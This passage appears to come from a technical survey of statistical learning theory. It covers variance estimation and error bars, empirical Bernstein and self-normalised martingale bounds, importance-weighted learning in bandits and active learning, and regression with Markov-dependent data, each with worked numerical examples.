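In linear regression we can compute the bracket exactly. Suppose there are 90 fixed features and 100 observations, the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and the true function is linear in the features. Least squares fits whatever part of the noise a combination of the features can reproduce, so $g$ is the projection of the noise vector onto a 90-dimensional space. The noise correlation $\sum_tw_tg_t$ and the bracket then both equal $\sum_tg_t^2$, which has expected value $90\sigma^2$. The expected sum of squared residuals is the remaining $10\sigma^2$, so dividing that sum by 100 gives on average one tenth of the true variance.

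The textbook correction is to divide by $100-90=10$ instead, which makes the estimate right on average. The estimate can still be far too small, because it rests on only ten dimensions of noise. If the noise is normal, the estimate has a 1% chance of falling below 26% of the true variance. With 100 features, the residuals are zero and the corrected formula becomes zero divided by zero. For a neural network, there is no agreed number to subtract, and a network with more parameters than data points can often fit every outcome exactly.

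### The Gaussian likelihood has no minimum

Many regression networks predict a variance as well as a mean for each input. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which for a residual $r$ and a predicted variance $s$ is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\ln s+\frac{r^2}s\Big),$$

apart from a constant. For a fixed residual the loss is smallest at $s=r^2$. If $r=0$, it decreases without limit as $s$ approaches zero.

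Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, describe how training can drive the predicted variance $s$ towards zero. As the network comes to interpolate the data, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ approaches $1/(2s)$, which is positive and grows as $s$ shrinks. Each step of gradient descent therefore lowers the variance, and does so increasingly fast. Suppose the true noise variance is 1, but training has reduced a residual to 0.001 and the predicted variance to its square, 0.000001. A new outcome at the same input that differs from the prediction by 1 then has a loss of about 500,000, compared with 0.5 under the correct variance.

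When a network predicts a separate variance for each input, the loss can become unbounded if just one residual vanishes, whereas with one variance for all inputs, every residual would have to vanish. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) points out that once the mean passes exactly through a single data point, nothing limits the precision (one over the variance) there.

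The unregularised problem has no finite minimiser, and penalising only the mean function or only the precision function still leaves the loss unbounded below. If we penalise only variation in the mean, we can set the mean to a constant equal to one of the outcomes and let the variance at that outcome's input go to zero. If we penalise only variation in the precision, the mean can interpolate all the data while a single variance shared by all inputs goes to zero.

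With penalties on both the mean and the variance, a solution can exist but may not be useful. Too little regularisation of the mean leads to interpolation, and too much flattens the mean, so the network fits real structure as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found sharp transitions between these regimes, with a comparatively narrow stable region between them and considerable variation between repeated runs. They reduce the search over the two penalty strengths to one line, and report well-calibrated uncertainty on standard regression data sets and a large climate simulation.

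Putting a floor under the predicted variance also makes the loss bounded. However, the fitted variance at an interpolated point then equals the floor, so whoever chooses the floor sets the width of the error bar. With a floor of 0.01 in the previous example, the loss on the fresh outcome falls from 500,000 to 48, but the predicted standard deviation is still ten times too small.

Held-out data remove the cause. If $\hat f$ is fixed before the held-out outcomes arrive, its errors $g_t$ can no longer correlate with their noise, and given the past and the input

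$$\mathbb E\big[(w_t-g_t)^2\big]=\mathbb E[w_t^2]+g_t^2 .$$

On average, the held-out squared residuals overestimate the variance by the squared error of the estimated mean. For dependent data, the held-out part must come after the training part, because otherwise $\hat f$ may depend on the held-out noise.

Jordahn and colleagues freeze a trained network and fit the variance on held-out data, as a simple function of the network's internal representations. They use intermediate layers as well as the last, because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information that matters for the variance. On QM9, a data set of small molecules, combining one variance estimate per layer gave a negative log-likelihood of −3.46 for internal energy at absolute zero, compared with −2.98 for the best network that learned mean and variance together. For polarisability the joint network did better,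 with −1.40 against −1.04. They also found that many existing joint methods work well after recalibration on held-out data, but that their variances shrink to nearly zero without recalibration.

### Error bars from observed squares

Freedman's inequality needs a limit on the predictable variance, which is rarely known. An *empirical Bernstein bound* uses squares computed from the data instead. The simplest derivation starts from an inequality for a single increment $D\ge-1$ and any $\lambda$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

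$$e^{\lambda D-\psi_E(\lambda)D^2}\le1+\lambda D,\qquad\psi_E(\lambda)=-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda .$$

For a martingale difference, taking the expectation given the past leaves at most 1 on the right. So $\exp(\lambda S_t-\psi_E(\lambda)\sum_{i\le t}D_i^2)$ is a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S_n<\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\psi_E(\lambda)\sum_tD_t^2}\lambda$$

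for all $n$ at once. With $\lambda=1/4$ and $\delta=0.01$ this is $18.4+0.15\sum_tD_t^2$. If the squares add up to 100, the bound is 33.5, nearly the same as Freedman's 33 for a variance known in advance to be at most 100. If they add up to zero, the bound is still 18.4. The term $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ keeps the error bar open when the sample happens to contain no variation.

For losses, $D_t=\ell_t-p_t$, where the conditional mean $p_t$ is unknown. We can replace $p_t$ in the squares with any predictable guess $\hat p_t$ between 0 and 1, such as the average of the earlier losses. The proof still works because $1+\lambda(p_t-\hat p_t)\le e^{\lambda(p_t-\hat p_t)}$. As with held-out data, choosing the guess before seeing $\ell_t$ makes the squares too large on average, by $(p_t-\hat p_t)^2$, so a poor guess widens the error bar without invalidating it. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026),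 in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, state a version for a constant conditional mean in which $\lambda$ can also change at every step, provided it depends only on earlier data.

Yuan (2025), in *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only*, derives a bound without a free $\lambda$. For increments of size at most $b$, with probability at least $1-e^{-t_1}-e^{-t_2}$,

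$$S_n\le\sqrt{2t_1Q_n+b^2t_1t_2}+b\sqrt{t_1t_2}+\tfrac13bt_1,\qquad Q_n=\sum_tD_t^2 .$$

The proof combines a Bernstein bound on $S_n$ with the one-sided inequality, which keeps $Q_n$ from falling far below the predictable variance. Yuan allots most of the failure probability to the Bernstein bound and very little to the one-sided inequality. Estimating the variance then affects only the smaller terms, and for large $n$ the leading constant is the same as with a known variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009) split the failure probability equally, and their inequality never reaches that constant.

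Yuan's bound requires the total predictable variance to be a fixed number, because the choice of $\lambda$ depends on it in both parts of the proof. Yuan shows that without this condition, the bound can fail with probability approaching 1. The reason is the same as in the stopped coin game, where each squared increment equals its conditional variance.

One can also build a supermartingale from $S_n$ and $Q_n$ together, with no $\lambda$ left in it. Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, takes one from an online learning algorithm. For increments of size at most 1, it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $n$,

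$$\frac{S_n^2}{2(\gamma^2+Q_n+|S_n|)}<\ln\frac1\delta+\frac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{Q_n}{\gamma^2}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is any positive constant chosen in advance. This allows a random variance at the cost of an extra logarithm. Mhammedi uses such bounds to decide whether to replace a current hypothesis when new data arrive. The procedure switches only if the comparison guarantees a lower risk, so that more data do not make the result worse.

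For 10,000 increments of size at most 1 and $\delta=0.01$, the bounds on the sum compare as follows.

| Bound | Condition on the variance | Squares add up to 100 | Squares add up to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman | known to be at most 100 | 33 | 33 |
| Fixed $\lambda=1/4$ | none | 33.5 | 18 |
| Yuan, with $t_2=\ln(\sqrt n/\delta)$ | total not random | 39 | 15 |
| Mhammedi, with $\gamma^2=10$ | none | 42 | 15 |

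Inequalities that bound a martingale relative to the sum of its squared increments are called *self-normalised*. One of the oldest, by Victor de la Peña, allows increments of any size if each is symmetric given the past. For an increment $D$, averaging $e^{\lambda D-\lambda^2D^2/2}$ over the two signs of $D$ gives $\cosh(\lambda D)e^{-\lambda^2D^2/2}$, which is at most 1. The bound still holds when an increment is very large because that increment also increases the sum of squares.

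The sample variance of the losses can also give the wrong variance for their average when the losses are correlated. The spam filter whose errors come in runs has a long-run error rate of 0.2, so its losses have a variance of 0.16. But neighbouring losses have a correlation of 1/2, which halves with each further message, and this about triples the variance of the average over a long run. Over 10,000 messages the average has a standard deviation of 0.0069, while the formula that ignores correlation gives 0.0040. For such sequences, Yuan adds up the losses in blocks and estimates the variance from the block totals, which reflect the correlation between neighbours.

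### Penalising the sample variance

A learner can also use error bars that differ between hypotheses to choose among them. Maurer and Pontil proposed *sample-variance penalisation*, which minimises the average loss plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\hat V(f)/n}$, where $\hat V(f)$ is the sample variance of hypothesis $f$'s losses.

Suppose one hypothesis always has a loss of 0.5 and the other makes an error with probability 0.505. With 10,000 independent observations, the second has the lower average loss about 16% of the time, and ERM chooses it. If we add a penalty of $\sqrt{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ to each average loss, with $\delta=0.01$, the second is chosen only when its average loss is lower by at least 0.016, which happens about once in 100,000 samples.

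The penalty helps only if the sample variance is close to the true variance. Suppose a third hypothesis has a loss of 0.49 except on one input in 10,000, where its loss is 10,000. Its risk is about 1.5. In 37% of samples the bad input doesn't occur, so the average loss is 0.49 and the sample variance is zero, both misleadingly low. The full empirical Bernstein bound also has a term proportional to the range of the losses divided by $n$. If all hypotheses share the same range, that term doesn't affect which one we choose, but it weakens the guarantee, as it should.

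### Bounds on the variance itself

Sometimes the goal is to estimate the variance itself, for example when an experimenter divides subjects between treatments according to how variable each treatment's outcomes are. Older bounds, including Maurer and Pontil's, use a worst-case limit on how much the squared deviations can fluctuate. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas instead estimate that fluctuation from the data, by applying an empirical Bernstein bound to the squared deviations $(X_t-\hat\mu_t)^2$, where $\hat\mu_t$ is a predictable guess of the mean. They assume that the observations $X_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and that their mean and variance given the past are constant.

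The error in $\hat\mu_t$ only makes the squares larger, so an upper bound on the variance still holds, but a lower bound requires subtracting a limit on that error. For 10,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with variance 0.083 and $\delta=0.01$, bounding the fourth moment by the variance, as in the calculation with $w_t^4\le b^2w_t^2$, puts the upper limit about 0.009 above the estimate. The leading term of the new bound is 0.0023.

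### Why regression weights need a floor

When some observations are much noisier than others, dividing each squared residual by that observation's variance improves least squares. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) analyses this for linear functions of $d$ features when the learner's own choices determine the inputs. Its self-normalised inequality bounds the correlation between noise and features, divided by the square root of the features' accumulated squares. For noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$ and size at most $R$, the bound is of order $\sigma\sqrt d + R$ up to logarithms, whereas earlier versions gave $R\sqrt d$.

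Dividing observation $t$ by a chosen scale $\bar\sigma_t$ divides its noise too. If $\bar\sigma_t$ is at least the true standard deviation, the rescaled noise has variance at most 1, and the bound becomes

$$8\sqrt{d\,\ln(\cdots)\,\ln(4n^2/\delta)}+\frac{4R}{\bar\sigma_{\min}}\ln(4n^2/\delta),$$

where $\bar\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest scale used so far. An underestimate breaks the first term, because the rescaled variance is then above 1 and the confidence region may miss the truth. A scale that is correct but tiny inflates the second.

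The standard deviations used in the weights need a floor even when the exact variances are known. Suppose the noise is zero except for a jump of size 1, in a random direction, once in 10,000 observations. Its standard deviation is 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 turns the jump into one of size 100, as large as the standard deviation of the sum of all 10,000 rescaled noises. Zhou and colleagues therefore use $\bar\sigma_t=\max\{R/\sqrt d,\sigma_t\}$, which keeps $R/\bar\sigma_{\min}$ at or below $\sqrt d$, the order of the first term.

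One reinforcement-learning algorithm has to estimate the variance of the next state's value, meaning the reward the agent can still collect. This value is at most $H$ in an episode of $H$ steps. The algorithm estimates the mean of the value with one regression and the mean of its square with another, then subtracts the square of the first estimate from the second. The result can be too small or even negative, so the algorithm adds a margin that covers the estimation error with high probability, then applies a floor of $H^2/d$. The variances in an episode add up to order $H^2$, or about $H$ per step, so the floor keeps the total at order $H^2$ when $d$ is at least $H$. In that case, after enough episodes, the bound on lost reward improves by a factor of $\sqrt H$ over the unweighted method.

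Di, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work with a fixed data set and general functions. They estimate the variance on one half of the data and run the weighted regression on the other, so the weights do not depend on the noise they multiply. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they subtract the error margin from the estimate, but they never let the result fall below 1. Once the data set is large enough that the margin is at most 1, the result is at least half the larger of the true variance and 1, and an underestimate of that size changes only constants in the bound.

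A fixed floor is unnecessary where an observation can barely change the fit. In *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) cap each weight at the smaller of $1/\sigma^2$ and a number that falls as the remaining candidate functions disagree more about the current input. An observation gets a very large weight only if the noise is small and the candidates already nearly agree. Pacchiano gets a similar effect by fitting separate regressions to inputs with different levels of disagreement. If the candidates differ by at most $\tau$ at every input in a group, the increment-size term in Freedman's inequality shrinks in proportion to $\tau$.

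Even with perfect weights and little noise, a learner may still have to search for the best action. Jia and colleagues give an example with deterministic rewards, in which a safe action always yields 1/2, one unknown combination of situation and action yields 1, and every other combination yields 0. A trial reveals only whether the combination tried yields 1, so the learner has to keep searching to find the one that does. Their best bound for a small number of actions assumes that the learner sees each round's variance before acting. They leave open whether a learner who never sees the variances can match it.

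## What changes when the learner chooses which data it sees?

Bandit algorithms, active learners and adaptive experiments all use past results to choose what to observe next. The martingale inequalities still apply, but the conditional risk is now averaged over the data the learner chose to collect. ERM can nearly minimise this risk and still do badly on the cases the user cares about.

Suppose a learner has two actions, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 1, and takes B in only 1% of rounds. If it fits a constant prediction of the reward by least squares, ERM predicts the average reward in the data, about 0.01. If we care about both actions equally, the best constant is 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for ERM's prediction. Concentration still holds here, since the average loss and conditional risk agree closely. More data of the same kind will only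 bring the prediction closer to 0.01.

### Accurate only where the data are

The bias disappears if each hypothesis can predict a different reward for each action. The class is then realisable, so a hypothesis's excess risk is its squared distance from the true function, and the true function is the best hypothesis whichever actions the learner takes. With constant hypotheses, the best prediction lies between the rewards for A and B and depends on how often the learner takes each action.

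Realisability doesn't make up for missing data, though. In the running example of 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.01$, the total squared distance between ERM's choice and the truth is at most 23 on the observed inputs. Suppose the action is the only input. If the learner took action B 5,000 times, its prediction for B is off by at most 0.07. If it took B 100 times, the prediction could be off by as much as 0.48, and if it never took B, the bound places no limit on the error. The least-squares guarantee in Wang and colleagues has the same restriction, because it bounds the squared error only under the policies that collected the data, whatever they were.

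### Dividing by the sampling probability

To estimate a different risk from the one we sampled, we can reweight the losses. Let $x_t$ be the context, meaning the input the learner sees before it acts, and let $p_t(a\mid x)$ be the probability with which it takes action $a$ in round $t$. Let $q(a\mid x)$ be the mix of actions we care about. *Importance weighting* multiplies each loss by

$$w_t=\frac{q(a_t\mid x_t)}{p_t(a_t\mid x_t)} .$$

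If $\ell(f;x,a)$ is the expected loss of $f$ for a given context and action, then

$$\mathbb E\big[w_t\ell_t(f)\mid\mathcal G_{t-1},x_t\big]=\sum_ap_t(a\mid x_t)\,\frac{q(a\mid x_t)}{p_t(a\mid x_t)}\,\ell(f;x_t,a)=\sum_aq(a\mid x_t)\,\ell(f;x_t,a).$$

The sampling probabilities cancel when we take the expectation of $w_t\ell_t(f)$ given the past. If the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, this expectation is the same number $R(f)$, the *target risk*, in every round. So $w_t\ell_t(f)-R(f)$ is a martingale difference, and weighted ERM minimises the average of $w_t\ell_t(f)$, which is an unbiased estimate of $R(f)$. In the example with two actions and equal target weights, each observation of B gets a weight of 50 and each observation of A about 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the fitted constant is 0.5, give or take 0.025.

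Weighting the losses increases their range and variance. If no weight exceeds $\gamma$, a weighted loss can be as large as $\gamma$. Its second moment is also at most $\gamma$, rather than $\gamma^2$, because large weights are rare. For example, a weight of 100 occurs only when the learner takes an action it had given a probability of at most 0.01.

Azuma–Hoeffding ignores this rarity. Suppose that in the running example the target rule always takes an action to which the learner gives a probability of 0.01, so that $\gamma=100$. The bound on the gap between weighted average loss and target risk is then 2.4, which means nothing for losses between 0 and 1. With increments of size at most 100 and a total variance of at most $10{,}000\cdot100=10^6$, Freedman's inequality gives

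$$\frac{\sqrt{2\cdot10^6\ln(N/\delta)}+\tfrac23\cdot100\ln(N/\delta)}{10{,}000}\approx0.56 .$$

We can halve this bound by subtracting 0.5 from every loss before weighting. ERM still chooses the same hypothesis, because the total we subtract does not depend on $f$. The weighted losses are now at most 50 in absolute value and their second moment is at most 25, so the bound falls to 0.28. It would have been 0.024 if all 10,000 observations had come from the target rule.

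Weighting cannot help with an action that had zero probability of being chosen. Algorithms that always take the action with the highest optimistic estimate produce data with this problem. To keep the data usable later, an experimenter can set an *exploration floor*, a minimum probability for every action.

### When exploration fades

Exploring reduces reward, so most bandit algorithms explore less as they learn. An *$\epsilon$-greedy* algorithm takes a random action with probability $\epsilon_t$ in round $t$ and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If $\epsilon_t=t^{-\beta}$, the largest weights grow in proportion to $t^\beta$.

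Bibaut and colleagues prove that over $T$ rounds the excess target risk of weighted ERM then shrinks like $T^{-(1-\beta)/2}$, provided the class is not too rich. One would expect this rate from Freedman's inequality, since each weighted loss has a variance of order $T^\beta$ and the average of $T$ of them fluctuates by about $\sqrt{T^\beta/T}$. An earlier bound by Ruohan Zhan and colleagues, for learning which action to take in each context, shrinks only like $T^{-(1/2-\beta)}$. Zhan and colleagues had also shown that no method can in general beat $T^{-(1-\beta)/2}$, the rate that the newer bound achieves.

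For a million rounds, the rates compare as follows if we ignore constants.

| $\beta$ | Rounds with a random action | $T^{-(1-\beta)/2}$ | $T^{-(1/2-\beta)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1/4 | 42,000 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 15,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 2,000 | 0.03 | 1 |

The older proof loses a factor because it measures the size of the weighted losses under the worst possible distribution, in which a large weight could appear every time. Bibaut and colleagues measure it under the distribution that produced the data. They also cover the unweighted losses and attach the weights afterwards. At the finest scale of their chaining argument, only the weighted average of a small approximation error remains. Its expected value equals the expected error under the target mix, however large the weights are.

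Their theorems require independent contexts, outcomes that depend only on the current context and action, sampling probabilities that the analyst knows, and a non-random bound on the weights in each round. They do not require a realisable class. Contexts are not independent in a trial whose participants affect one another, for example by passing on an infection, and separate work by Bibaut and colleagues relies on fading dependence instead.

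For squared error and a convex class, weighted ERM has a fast rate, close to $\gamma/T$ for small classes. A finite class is not convex, so the fast rate still requires realisability in that case. Repeating the single-$\lambda$ argument with weights of up to 100 multiplies the earlier bound of 132 on the total squared distance by 100, so bringing the mean squared distance back to 0.013 takes a million observations. But in a realisable class we get the same bound without weighting, because a squared distance averaged over the target mix is at most 100 times its average over the learner's mix. Since weighting adds variance, it is useful only when the class may not contain the truth.

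Experiments by Bibaut and colleagues agree with this. They turned 51 classification data sets into bandit problems, in which the learner sees the features of an example, names a class, and receives a noisy reward with a mean of 1 if the class is right and 0 otherwise. An $\epsilon$-greedy algorithm collected 100,000 rounds of data with $\epsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$, so by the end it was exploring about 2% of the time. They fitted models of the reward to these data, tested them on 1,000 new rounds with uniformly random actions, and repeated the process 64 times.

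For linear models, importance weighting clearly beat unweighted ERM and five other weighting schemes, including one that used the square root of the weights. The advantage was even larger for the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. For decision trees, which can represent these rewards much better, all the methods performed about equally.

### What is a better policy worth?

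Weighted ERM can also learn a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each context, by using the negative reward as the loss. After an adaptive experiment, someone may want to know how much better the best policy in a class is than a baseline such as treating nobody. Choosing the policy with the highest weighted reward and reporting that reward repeats the mistake of applying a bound for a fixed hypothesis to the one ERM selected.

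*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, from October 2026, avoids this by learning a policy from the first $t-1$ rounds and evaluating it on round $t$. The learned policy is then predictable, so the evaluation errors are martingale differences and their suitably scaled sum is approximately normal. The estimator divides each evaluation by an estimated standard deviation, with a floor to keep the divisor from getting too close to zero. The learned policies are still slightly worse than the best one. If the smallest sampling probability decays like $t^{-\alpha}$, the confidence interval after $n$ rounds has a width of order $n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$. Existing bounds on the loss from using the learned policies were of the same order, so this loss could have shifted the estimate by as much as the interval's width.

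To show that the loss is smaller, the authors prove a uniform martingale bound. For a class of VC type with dimension $v$, all the weighted estimates are simultaneously within a constant multiple of

$$n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}\big(\sqrt v+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\big)+n^{-(1-\alpha)}\big(v\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)\big)\ln n$$

of their true values, except with probability of order $\delta+e^{-cn^{1-\alpha}}$ for some constant $c>0$. The proof treats all $n$ contexts as known from the start. This is legitimate because the learner's actions do not influence the contexts, so the errors from the random actions and outcomes remain martingale differences. It has two advantages. The covers may depend on the contexts, so ordinary VC dimension is enough and sequential covers are unnecessary. The cap that Freedman's inequality requires on the predictable variance also becomes a known number at every link of the chain.

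A local version of the bound then gives the faster rate. As the learned policy improves, it disagrees with the nearest best policy in fewer contexts, so the weighted difference between them has a smaller variance. For any fixed source of data, the expected loss from learning therefore shrinks strictly faster than $n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$, even if several policies are tied for best. This is consistent with the lower bound by Zhan and colleagues, which takes the worst source separately for each $n$. The theorem does not give a sample size at which the loss becomes negligible.

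In simulations, that sample size mattered. With 250 runs per setting and up to 15,000 rounds, the nominal 95% intervals covered the truth about 95% of the time for $\alpha$ up to 0.25, but only 77–82% of the time for $\alpha=0.5$. Learning and evaluating on the same data gave coverage of 51–66%. In a second simulation, built from people's ratings of jokes, doing so gave coverage of only 2–10%.

The authors also reanalysed an experiment in Jordan by Stefano Caria and colleagues, who assigned 3,770 Syrian refugees and Jordanian job-seekers to a control group, a cash payment, interview training or a planning exercise. The assignment probabilities adapted to the results but never fell below 5%. With the new method, the estimated gain in employment after two months from the best targeting is 2.1 percentage points (interval −1.5 to 5.7). The original Bayesian method gives 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9),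 but it assumes that each group has a single best treatment. For Syrians alone, the new estimate is 7.1 points (1.3 to 13.0), and this is the only one of nine such intervals that excludes zero. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the nine would lie wholly above zero even if targeting did nothing could be as high as 22.5%, so the result for Syrians is suggestive at best.

### Keeping the best hypothesis in play

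In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), an active learner requests the label of each input with probability $p_t$ and gives each label it receives a weight of $1/p_t$. The paper's general guarantee uses Azuma's inequality and requires $p_t$ to stay above a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 0.01, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 4.9 in the running example.

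They remove the floor by choosing $p_t$ carefully. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that are still in play, much as regressor elimination does, and sets

$$p_t=\max_{f,g,y}\big[\ell(f(x_t),y)-\ell(g(x_t),y)\big],$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over the hypotheses in play and $y$ over the possible labels. If all of them would have nearly the same loss on this input whatever the label, the label could hardly separate them, and the algorithm rarely asks for it. For 0–1 loss, $p_t$ is 1 when the hypotheses disagree about $x_t$ and 0 when they agree.

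A weight can now be huge, but the *difference* between two weighted losses cannot. For any two hypotheses in play, the difference in their losses is at most $p_t$, so dividing it by $p_t$ gives a number between −1 and 1. Azuma–Hoeffding therefore applies to comparisons without any floor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted data misjudge the difference in risk between any two surviving hypotheses by at most

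$$\Delta_t=\sqrt{\frac8t\ln\frac{2t(t+1)N^2}\delta}$$

at every step $t$. The algorithm discards a hypothesis only when its weighted average loss exceeds the smallest one by more than $\Delta_t$. The best hypothesis has no larger a risk than its rivals, so its average can never exceed theirs by that much, and it always survives. Any other survivor has a risk within $2\Delta_{t-1}$ of the best.

The proof by Beygelzimer and colleagues bounds the increments by assuming that both hypotheses survive until the end, which isn't known in advance. We can repair the proof by setting the increments to zero once either hypothesis is eliminated. Whether a hypothesis remains at step $t$ depends only on earlier data, so the modified process is still a martingale, and it equals the original for every pair that survives.

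In the running example, $\Delta_t$ is 0.17 after 10,000 inputs, so the surviving hypotheses have an excess risk of at most 0.35. Using the length of the interval containing the increments, instead of their largest absolute value, would halve both numbers. Even the halved excess risk is well above the 0.049 for ERM with all the labels, partly because the bound covers every pair of hypotheses at every step.

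The number of labels this avoids depends on the problem. If the loss has suitable slopes and the surviving hypotheses do not disagree too much, the expected number of labels requested for $T$ inputs grows roughly like $L^*T+\sqrt{T\ln N}$, where $L^*$ is the risk of the best hypothesis. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that no active learner can avoid a term proportional to $L^*T$, so the reduction is large only when some hypothesis is nearly perfect. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) uses the same weights for streaming active learning, with an identity that holds in expectation.

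### Exploration that nobody has to force

In some problems the objective itself keeps the learner exploring. Wang and colleagues, whose bandit algorithm refits a reward model by least squares before every round, study an objective equal to the expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Objectives of this kind are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a reward model $R$, the policy that maximises it is

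$$\pi_R(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a')}} .$$

Their algorithm draws each action from this policy, using the current estimate of $R$. They call this greedy sampling because it adds no bonus for uncertain actions and sets no minimum exploration rate.

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula still keeps each action's probability at or above $e^{-\eta}$ times its reference probability. For the same reason, the probabilities that two such policies give to an action differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. A reward model's mean squared error under the next policy is therefore at most $e^{2\eta}$ times its average over the past policies. Because the class is realisable, the learner never has to weight its data, and the ratio of probabilities appears only in the proof.

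For $\eta=1$ the factor is 7.4. After 10,000 rounds of the running example, the mean squared error is 0.013 under past policies, so it is at most 0.10 under the next policy. For $\eta=2$ the factor is 55 and the bound is 0.72, which is nearly useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues add up the errors over $T$ rounds and bound the total loss relative to the best policy by a constant times $\eta e^{2\eta}\ln T\,\ln(NT/\delta)$. Earlier bounds for this problem contain the *eluder dimension* of the class, which measures how long a sequence of inputs can be if, at each new input, some functions that agreed on the earlier ones disagree. This dimension can be very large for rich classes. An algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty has a bound with the eluder dimension in place of $e^{2\eta}\ln T$. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling over 10,000 rounds has the better bound if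 the eluder dimension is above about 68 when $\eta=1$, or above about 3,700 when $\eta=3$.

Similar results hold when the learner sees only which of two actions someone prefers. The learner draws one action from its learned policy and the other from the reference policy. For general preferences, the factor becomes $e^{3\eta}$.

Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on a small synthetic problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, over 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds, with $\eta$ ranging from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling lost much less reward for small and moderate $\eta$, but the algorithm with the bonus did better for large $\eta$. The theorem for greedy sampling covers only the lower end of this range, because the factor $e^{2\eta}$ is about 485 million at $\eta=10$. When $\eta$ is very large, the policy puts almost all its probability on the action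 that currently looks best, so a greedy learner can stay with a poor action after a few unlucky rewards.

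## What happens when the noise has a predictable part or heavy tails?

The fast rate for least squares depends on the noise having mean zero given the past and the current input, and on its exponential moments being finite. The first condition fails if the class leaves out the true conditional mean, because part of every residual is then predictable. The second fails if the noise has heavy tails. A class that is neither convex nor realisable causes a third problem, even with independent data.

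### Residuals that the past predicts

Let $f^*$ be the best function in the class and $h_t=\mathbb E[y_t\mid\mathcal G_{t-1},x_t]$ the true conditional mean. The residual of $f^*$ is

$$w_t=(y_t-h_t)+(h_t-f^*(x_t)).$$

The first bracket has mean zero given the past and the input. The second is zero if the problem is realisable. Otherwise, it is known once we see $x_t$, and the noise correlation $\sum_tw_tg_t$ in the basic inequality is no longer a martingale.

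Suppose a machine has modes $x_t=+1$ and $x_t=-1$ and switches with probability 0.01 at each step. The outcome is always 1, with no noise, but the class contains only the functions $f(x)=ax$. On a fresh run, the expected squared error is $1+a^2$, so the best choice is $a=0$. ERM chooses the average of the observed $x_t$. With 10,000 independent inputs, the square of that average would have an expected value of 0.0001. With this machine it is 0.0099, the same as with about 101 independent inputs, because the machine tends to stay in one mode for many steps. If we added the constant function 1 to the class, the problem would be realisable and ERM would make no error.

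Azuma–Hoeffding still bounds the loss gap in this example, but only for the path the run took. In a typical run, the machine spends about 55% of its time in one mode, and ERM fits that imbalance.

No other method can do much better. Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, proved the lower bound that Ziemann and Tu cite. They consider linear regression with $d$ features when the inputs form a Markov chain, whose next state depends only on the current one. The *mixing time* $\tau$ is the number of steps after which the starting state changes the probability of any event by at most 1/4. For the machine it is 35. If the noise may depend on the input and $n$ is large enough, every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least

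$$c\,\frac{\tau\sigma^2d}{n}$$

for some constant $c$, where $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared residual of the best linear function. With independent data the factor $\tau$ would be absent.

The proof uses chains like this machine. Suppose a second machine leaves mode $+1$ with probability 0.011 instead of 0.01. It spends slightly less time in that mode, so the best coefficient is −0.048 instead of 0. In 10,000 steps, either machine leaves mode $+1$ about 50 times, give or take five, which is too few to tell them apart reliably. Any coefficient a method returns is wrong for at least one of the machines.

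Keeping only about one observation per mixing time, up to a logarithmic factor, achieves the lower bound up to logarithms. Using all the data can be worse. Bresler and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size can stay biased on such data however long it runs. If the noise is independent of the inputs, the factor $\tau$ disappears from the noise term, and running several copies of gradient descent in parallel achieves the rate for independent data up to logarithms.

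*Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence* (2026) adapts the lower-bound argument to the 0–1 loss of classifiers that vote.

Dependence can still increase the error when the problem is realisable. In another example by Bresler and colleagues, a chain may take a long time to visit a rare state, and no method can learn the outcome there until it does. The resulting error decays exponentially in $n/\tau$, so it affects the burn-in time but not the eventual rate. *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes* (2026) also proves a mixing-time lower bound by constructing two models that no estimator can reliably tell apart using a short run.

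### Blocking

Without a martingale, we can use the fading of dependence instead. The *β-mixing coefficient* is

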